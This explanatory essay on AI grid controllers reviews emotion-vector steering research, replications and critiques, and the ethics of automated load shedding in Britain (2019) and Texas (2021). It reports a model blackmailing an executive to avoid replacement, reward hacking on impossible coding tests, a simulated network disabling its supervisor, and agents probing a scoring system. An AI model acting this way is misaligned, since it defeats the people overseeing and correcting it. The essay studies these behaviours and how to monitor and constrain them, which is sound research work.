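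The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain. As the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level, changing nothing else in the message, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Activation of the "surprised" vector rose sharply when a user mentioned an attached contract that was not there. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active as the model noted how much of its token budget it had used.

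The arrangement of the vectors also resembled the human pattern. They varied most along a direction that ran from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. The second direction roughly separated calm states from intense ones, with a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, since simpler models of word meaning might show something similar. This resemblance is weak evidence that the vectors influence anything the model does.

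### Steering the model

To test cause and effect, the researchers changed the activations while the model was running. This technique, called steering, replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + sNuₑ

where uₑ is the emotion's vector scaled to length 1, N is the average size of activations at that layer, and s is the steering strength. A positive s adds the emotion concept, and a negative s suppresses it.

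The researchers first tested the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of 64 activities, then converted its choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the "blissful" change and about 15% of the time after the "hostile" one.

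The next experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers. Python's built-in function took about 0.0005 seconds on the longest list, but the test allowed only 0.0001. The model could report that the requirement was impossible, or it could reward hack, which here meant passing the tests without solving the problem. It found that the numbers in the test lists rose in equal steps, so a formula could give the total at once. One of its solutions checked only ten numbers before applying the formula, so it would have given wrong answers for many other lists.

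Across the seven tasks, steering from −0.1 to +0.1 with "desperate" raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. The same change with "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

The blackmail experiment cast the model as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The table gives the rates for one version of this scenario and for the list-adding task, both at a steering strength of 0.05.

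| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list-adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Suppress "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral doubts. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone does not explain the results. A general disruption of the model's planning would not easily explain a rise from 22% to 72%, though it might account for part of the effect.

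When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model's reasoning contained outbursts in capital letters while it cheated. When they added "desperate", its reasoning on the list-adding task looked orderly and showed no clear sign of emotion. This may be the most worrying detail for a grid operator, because staff who read only a controller's explanations could miss such a change.

Adding the "calm" vector in every situation would not be a safe remedy either. In tests with mistaken users, adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" vector made the model more likely to agree with them, and suppressing these vectors made it harsher. A controller steered strongly toward calm might therefore agree too readily with an engineer who had misread the voltage.

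### Whose emotion it is, and how long it lasts

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions. They stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything, and they leave open whether language models could have subjective experience. They say many other representations probably contribute to blackmail and reward hacking.

The vectors are not specific to Claude. The same "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's plea to keep his affair secret and when it reasoned as Alex about its own situation. The researchers also found that, in dialogues, the model has one set of representations for the current speaker's emotion and a separate set for the other person's. Both sets worked in much the same way when the speakers were two unnamed people.

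The vectors also mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current or next few words, not a lasting mood. The researchers tried to train a detector for a speaker's underlying emotional state, and it worked fairly well on dialogues like those in its training data. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that a lasting state, if there is one, might take a form that their method would miss. The model can also recover the relevant emotion from earlier text when needed.

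The test for mood described earlier compares two copies of a controller, one after a quiet week and one after a bad week. If the controller is a language model, the bad week could influence its later orders through the written log. To check this, engineers could give one copy the full log, including its dramatic wording, and the other a plain table of the same facts, then compare their orders. If only the copy with the full log held extra reserve, a shorter or plainer log would be an easy fix.

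### Criticism and replication

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that the model interprets situations in a way somewhat like human appraisal. But they doubt that a fixed vector for each emotion is evidence of an emotional state, since brain studies find that the same emotion produces varying patterns of activity. They also argue that an emotion such as fear temporarily reorganises a person's thinking, whereas each of the model's computational steps has the same structure whatever vector is active. They conclude that the model has learned emotion concepts but does not have functional emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

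Anthropic's study found that the "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors were active when the model kept rechecking its answers in a long chain of reasoning. This complicates the criticism, because each step may use a fixed amount of computation, but a model that writes more steps spends longer on the problem. It isn't clear that the vectors caused the rechecking. The steering results are enough to show a functional emotion by the definition used so far, but not by Goldenberg and Gross's stricter one. Under either definition, a grid operator would need to know that steering changed how often the model cheated.

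Other researchers have repeated parts of the study on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues used two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main direction of variation again ran from unpleasant to pleasant, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation for intensity was weaker, reaching 0.45 with stories written by Gemma and only 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, so the choice of stories affects what the method finds. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar arrangement by pleasantness and intensity in three other open-weight models.

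Hollowell (2026) closely followed the original procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model that had only been pretrained, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for intensity, but the intensity result appeared only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions, so he did not count it as replicated. Because this model had never been trained to act as an assistant, the study supports the view that emotion concepts come from pretraining.

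Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested steering, which neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues did. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, they report that their own steering method changed models' reasoning, safety and multi-step behaviour, and that some emotions improved both ability and safety. This supports the general claim that emotion concepts affect behaviour, but not the particular rates of blackmail and reward hacking. Hollowell looked at eight recent papers and found that none had reproduced Anthropic's whole procedure.

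### A human motive or plain optimisation

In tests cited by Sofroniew and colleagues, models from all the developers studied resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test's scoring system worked.

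Blackmail to avoid replacement looks more like a human motive. One steered version of Claude wrote, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The steering results also fit a human-like motive better than a calculation of future reward. In the earlier grid example, whether a controller blocked shutdown depended on the discount factor, the penalty and what the reward counted. Steering the model toward "calm" reduced blackmail from 22% to 0% without changing any of these.

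An attack aimed at a scoring system looks more like plain optimisation. Any system trying to raise its score could benefit from knowing how the scorer works, whether or not it was trained on human text. But both explanations can apply. Cheating on an impossible programming test also looks like optimisation, yet adding "desperate" made Claude cheat every time on the list-adding task. METR judged what the agents were trying to achieve, so emotion concepts may still have affected how far they went.

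Safeguards that weaken an optimiser's incentive to resist shutdown, such as a shorter planning horizon, would not necessarily stop a language model from following a pattern it had learned from stories about people under threat. Unlike in the grid example, engineers can't work out a threshold for that behaviour in advance, so they have to measure how often it happens.

### Role-play with real controls

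Maarten Boudry, the philosopher who recommended conditional goals in his essay for Human Progress, thinks the blackmail is much less alarming than it sounds. Language models are extremely good at continuing a story, and in his view every detail of this one pointed to blackmail. The prompt presented replacement as a kind of death, and sympathetic colleagues mourned as if a friend were about to be executed. A model given a romance would have continued that just as readily. Boudry quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that such behaviours are not "properties inherent to models" but role-play that depends heavily on context.

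Anthropic's own procedure gives this objection some support. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test, and so never blackmailed anyone. Models can evidently detect the artificiality that Boudry describes. But that also makes the final version's good behaviour weak evidence of what it would do in a situation it believed to be real.

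The same fictional emails led to blackmail in 0% to 72% of runs, depending on which emotion concept the researchers steered the model toward or away from. The story made blackmail possible and perhaps tempting, but it does not fully explain the behavior, which also depended on the model's internal state.

Boudry concedes that role-play that works like deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to someone's email and bank account, and he regards these agents as unpredictable and often incoherent. Sofroniew and colleagues make the related point that a language model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes that character also shapes the work. If a controller orders a circuit breaker to open because a desperate character would, the customers supplied through it lose power just as they would if the controller had a settled desire to disconnect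 them.

Boudry's objection also assumes that no separate agent is playing the role. Anthropic describes an opposing view, in which the model has its own aims and plays the assistant only because this serves them. If that were true, the character's good behaviour would be poor evidence about the system. The steering experiments don't show which view is right, because an emotion concept could influence either a role or an agent playing it.

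If Krier is right about context, operators could reduce the risk by controlling what the model reads. A controller doesn't need staff emails or farewell messages, and it could receive notice of its replacement as an ordinary line in a maintenance schedule. Emergencies are harder to handle this way, because the controller needs to be told about the failing line, the deadline and the city about to lose power, even though these details resemble the plot of a thriller. A language model's training text also covers engineers and off switches, and probably includes stories about computers that resist being switched off, so leaving staff rotas out of the controller's data protects less than it would for an agent trained in a simulator.

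Engineers could limit the model's actions without knowing which account of its behaviour is correct. Software outside the model could reject any order that would overload a line, and engineers could prevent the model from changing the demand figures its orders depend on. Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest monitoring the emotion vectors during use, so that a surge in the "desperate" vector would trigger a human review. Such a monitor might have caught the cheating that the written reasoning did not reveal, but it needs access to the model's internal activations. The GridMind prototype used language models through remote services, and an operator with that arrangement would depend on the models' developer to run the monitor.

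Sofroniew and colleagues warn against training a model to hide signs of distress, because it might learn to conceal the underlying state and could start concealing other things too. They think it may work better to choose pretraining text with more examples of people who stay composed under pressure.

### A controller trained only on grid data

The L2RPN agents did not learn from novels, emails or news reports, so they had no characters to imitate and no examples of people begging, bargaining or threatening when they are about to be replaced. Such an agent could still acquire an incentive to protect itself, but it would have no reason to do so the way a frightened employee would.

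The emotion-concept studies described here all examined language models. It is unclear whether anyone has looked for comparable states in a controller trained only on grid data. Anthropic's method would need some changes, because such a controller can't read or write stories. Engineers could instead label recordings from a simulator and calculate

v = h̄(before a failure) − h̄(normal operation)

where each h̄ is the controller's average activation in the five-minute steps of that kind. They would have to match the recordings for demand and time of day. Otherwise the vector might only distinguish hot afternoons from mild nights.

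A network that avoids overloads would probably contain such a signal, because it has to recognise danger. Finding the signal would not show that the controller had anything like fear. Engineers would still have to raise it on a calm day, as in the earlier test for spillover. If the controller then began to delay maintenance on the backup system, the signal would be affecting decisions beyond the protection of crowded lines.

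Engineers might also combine the two approaches by training a language model further with rewards for running a grid. That controller could cause trouble both through patterns it learned from people and through strategies that training strengthened because they raised the reward. Engineers would then learn little about it from testing an agent trained only in the simulator, and their tests of the original language model might be out of date after the first round of further training.

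## Whether a machine that feels nothing should decide who loses power

Even if a grid controller did its job well and accepted shutdown, people might still object to letting it make certain decisions. The clearest example is load shedding, which protects the grid by cutting off power to some customers. In very cold weather, a long outage can kill. Some people think no one should make such a choice unless they can feel for the people it harms.

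### Britain in 2019 and Texas in 2021

Before the British power cut of 9 August 2019, the system operator had enough backup to replace 1,000 MW of lost generation. After a lightning strike, the grid lost about 1,500 MW almost at once, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). The backup stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz, but about a minute after the strike another generator shut down and the frequency fell again. At 48.8 hertz, relays disconnected 892 MW of demand, about 4% of the national total, and 1.15 million customers lost power. The frequency rose back above 48.8 hertz within a fifth of a second, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes.

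No one decided during those seconds who would be cut off. The relays belong to a nine-stage scheme that can disconnect up to 60% of demand, according to E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by a committee of government, regulator and industry. National Grid ESO, the operator at the time, explained that regional network companies set the scheme's parameters in advance. So people had already chosen which circuits would be disconnected first, and devices that feel nothing carried out the choice.

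Texas had a much longer shortage in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations and disrupted their fuel supply. An average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for over two days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) by FERC and NERC. FERC is the federal energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards. The lost generation was equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, ordered local utilities to disconnect customers, and the cuts peaked at 20,000 MW. They lasted 70.5 hours, according to Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*.

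FERC describes this as the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and some died as a result. The official death toll for the whole storm was 246, according to PS-Wiki, while American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* mentions estimates as high as 700.

ERCOT's staff had strong human reasons not to cut off heating in freezing weather, but an operator too distressed to order the power cuts would have done more harm. The frequency of the 60-hertz grid fell to 59.3 hertz and stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below 59.4, more power stations could have disconnected to prevent damage, and a complete collapse might have left the state without power for weeks.

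### How engineers and officials set priorities

The simplest way to include such harm in a controller's objective is to put a price on it. The value of lost load estimates what customers would pay to keep a megawatt-hour of electricity, or would accept as compensation for losing it. It can serve as the penalty K in the dispatch formula. The earlier examples used £6,000, the figure Britain's balancing market adopted in 2018. The consultancy London Economics had estimated £16,940 in 2013 for households and small businesses at peak times on winter weekdays.

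Such a price makes it possible to compare cuts with the cost of preventing them. If every customer disconnected in August 2019 had been without power for the full 45 minutes, the loss would have been

892 MW × 0.75 hours × £6,000 = about £4 million

or about £11 million at the higher price. Britain's operator spent more than £270 million on reserve and frequency response in 2018/19, and E3C counted only one similar loss of generation in the previous 25 years. On these figures, an occasional cut could well be cheaper than enough extra reserve to prevent it.

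But the £4 million covers only the electricity that customers didn't receive, and trains and an oil refinery could be disrupted without losing their supply. Some trains shut themselves down because of the low frequency, which led to 371 cancelled services. The refinery's safety systems stopped the plant, which took several weeks to return to full operation.

A single price also doesn't reflect how long each person goes without power. Suppose a shortage requires a utility to disconnect a fifth of its customers for 60 hours. It could cut off the same fifth the whole time, or rotate the cut among five equal groups in two-hour turns. Both plans leave the same amount of demand unserved, so the cost K·u is the same. A designer who wants the controller to rotate the cuts could instead base the penalty on the square of each cut's length. The single long cut would then score 3,600 (60²), and the thirty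 short ones would total 120 (30 × 2²).

London Economics found that small businesses lost much more money per megawatt-hour of missing electricity than households did, so a controller that considered only these losses would cut off homes before shops, even on a freezing night. Officials therefore also use lists and rotas. Britain's emergency code for long shortages divides customers into 18 blocks, which take turns to lose power for three hours, and exempts some sites, such as major hospitals. A person who depends on a ventilator at home generally gets no exemption.

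The automatic scheme doesn't have even this protection, because its main purpose is to stop the frequency falling. In August 2019 it disconnected two hospitals and Newcastle airport, which switched to backup generators. E3C reported that the rules did not require network companies to spare any group of customers, that the network's layout limited their choice, and that there was no agreed definition of an "essential service". Ofgem said it expected the companies to consider how to avoid disconnecting critical sites in the early stages.

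Lists of critical sites can also cause outages to be shared unevenly, as happened in Texas. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, intended the outages to rotate, but the cuts were so deep that after many utilities spared the circuits serving critical sites, they had too few others to rotate. Some districts went without power for days while others never lost it.

### Thierry's "perfect psychopath"

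In 2023 the cognitive neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry argued that AI should advise people but never have executive power. In an essay republished by Bangor University, where he is a professor, he says that a system without emotion, empathy or a moral compass would be "the perfect psychopath". It might reason very well but be unable to weigh the emotional consequences of a rational decision. He imagines a powerful AI that is asked to solve the climate crisis and first proposes reducing the human population, because it has no human aversion to causing harm. He also gives the example of an AI that switches off heating systems in the middle of winter.

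The comparison assumes that people who lack normal emotional responses judge or act badly because of it. Psychologists have tested the claim about judgement. James Blair (1995) reported that psychopathic inmates did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. The inmates treated both as wrong even without a rule against them, perhaps because they wanted to look reformed.

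Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) redesigned the test to make this strategy useless. They told 109 inmates how many of the acts belonged in each category and had them sort the acts accordingly. An inmate's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but IQ and some components of the score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

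Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. All three groups considered it less acceptable to cause the harm by physical contact, such as pushing someone, than from a distance. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Their experiment is better evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong than that they don't care, because it measured judgements and not concern.

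Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 24 psychopathic inmates with 24 others and found the psychopaths more willing to accept harm caused from a distance. This difference matters more for a grid, because cutting off a district's power from a control room is harm of that kind. However, all these samples except Aharoni's were small, and answers to imaginary dilemmas are weak evidence of what anyone would actually do.

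The studies suggest that someone can recognise a harm without being moved to avoid it. This supports Thierry's worry in a modified form. A controller might accurately predict that a power cut will kill people and order it anyway, if its objective gives those deaths no weight. Balogh (2026) proves a simple version of this in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. If neither a learner's reward nor the information it uses depends on what counts as harm to others, then relabelling every harmful outcome as harmless does not change what it learns. Such a learner is not malicious, but it avoids harm only by accident.

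The analogy is weaker for motives. Psychopaths do have emotions; they can want money, excitement or revenge, and they have little concern for others to hold them back. A controller need not want any of these things. Thierry's climate example also depends on an objective that counts pollution and leaves out people. Compassion would correct that omission in a human planner, but a constraint against killing anyone would also rule out the plan, if the designers managed to define the constraint properly.

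### Hinton's mothers and LeCun's guardrails

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed giving advanced AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care about people. He expected any smart AI agent to develop the instrumental goals of staying alive and getting more control. He argued that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He also thought that most such AI mothers would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

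The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called this a simplified version of what he had proposed for years. He wanted AI that can act only to achieve the objectives people give it, within guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simple rules, such as not running people over. These built-in objectives would be the machine's equivalent of instincts. The hard-wired costs in his 2022 design take the same approach, so Byrnes's objection to that design applies here too.

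Others rejected the comparison with a mother. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN, in an interview carried by ABC 17 News, that it was "the wrong way to frame it", and called instead for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. The philosopher Paul Thagard considers maternal AI implausible because machines lack the biology behind human care. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes researchers who agree with him but think biochemistry is only part of the problem. They argue that a system displays simulated emotion for a strategic purpose.

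These proposals and objections differ over whether the machine has to feel anything. Thierry asks for feeling because he thinks a good decision requires a "human emotional core". Thagard's objection is decisive only if he is right that care must be felt. LeCun asks for terms in the system's objective and limits on what it may do to achieve that objective. Hinton uses the language of feeling, but the requirement Balogh quotes from him, that we must make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself", is about priority, and a system could meet it without feeling anything.

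Balogh tests what kind of term would be enough. In his simulated world, a "child" network can earn a reward by doing its own task or bring water to someone who asks for it, which earns thanks worth 3. If ignoring the request carries a penalty of 10, the network does better by ignoring the request once the reward for its own task exceeds 13. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,003. A fixed penalty therefore works only if the network's possible gain is limited. For example, if the value of every possible order lies between −£5 million and +£5 million, a penalty of more than £10 million always exceeds the gain from choosing one order over another.

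His alternative is a veto. A separate part of the system, which the network's own reward cannot alter, rates how acceptable each action is to the people affected. The network may choose only among actions that pass a threshold or, if none passes, among those with the highest rating. Networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. A grid controller could likewise first exclude every plan that cuts off a hospital unnecessarily, then choose the cheapest of the rest.

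The veto is less useful in a shortage, when every plan harms someone. Balogh rates an action by its effect on whoever it affects worst. By that rule, cutting off one street and cutting off a whole city would get the same rating if the worst-affected person suffered equally in both, and the controller could choose the city because it was cheaper. A grid controller would also have to count the people each plan harms. The veto also doesn't protect the supervisor. In a separate test, a network frequently disabled the "mother" network supervising it when the reward for its own task was twice the reward from being thanked for helping.

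### Written priorities with human approval

Even a controller with real maternal feelings might share power unfairly, because a mother puts her own child first. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) showed that compassion can distort an allocation. Participants heard an interview with a seriously ill girl and could then move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more or had waited longer. Nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those asked to stay objective.

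An operator during a shortage could make the same mistake after a moving telephone call from one district, while another district with greater need had no working telephones. Written priorities would apply to both districts alike. People could debate the list calmly, publish it and correct it after each emergency, and the controller would follow it as consistently at the end of a bad night as at the start. Their compassion would influence the decision when they wrote the list and approved the controller's plans. Responsibility would also stay with people and companies. After the 2019 cuts, the owners of the two large power stations that failed made voluntary payments of £4.5 million each.

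The arrangement fails when the list omits something important. ERCOT did not expect its blackouts to cut power to the sites that produce and process natural gas, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by Minnesota's association of municipal utilities. Many of these sites had never been identified as critical, so some of the cuts reduced the fuel supply to power stations during the shortage. Nobody knows by how much, because the records did not show which sites were critical. In Britain, the relays removed 892 MW of demand, but the transmission grid gained only about 350 MW, probably because the relays also disconnected small generators on the same circuits as customers.

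Compassion alone would not have revealed either problem. The Texas operators lacked information about the gas sites, and anxiety would not have provided it. A better model could have helped. Balogh found that a veto based only on immediate harm still allowed avoidable harm later. Cutting off an unstaffed gas compressor is similar because it hurts no one until the power station downstream runs out of fuel.

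People have an advantage when the unexpected information comes from another person. If a care home calls to say that its generator has failed, an operator doesn't need a rule to see that this matters. A controller that received only line flows and circuit numbers could not respond. Engineers could have it forward any message that doesn't fit its categories to a person, but that person would need to be available and have the authority to change which circuits lose power. In a statewide emergency there might be thousands of such calls.

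Speed also limits human approval. In August 2019, the relays disconnected customers within 80 seconds of the lightning strike, according to Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?*, and for much of that time the backup looked as though it might be enough. The Iberian cascade was about as fast. In such cases people can only approve rules in advance, so anything the rules don't cover happens without human approval. People can also act hastily afterwards. Ofgem found that two British network companies had reconnected customers before the operator instructed them to, which could have endangered the recovery.

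In Texas, the first cuts had to happen within minutes, but the shortage then lasted almost three days, long enough for people to review each new round of cuts. A controller could have proposed which districts to reconnect and which to disconnect instead, and staff could have added each gas site to the list of sites protected from cuts as soon as its owner reported losing power.
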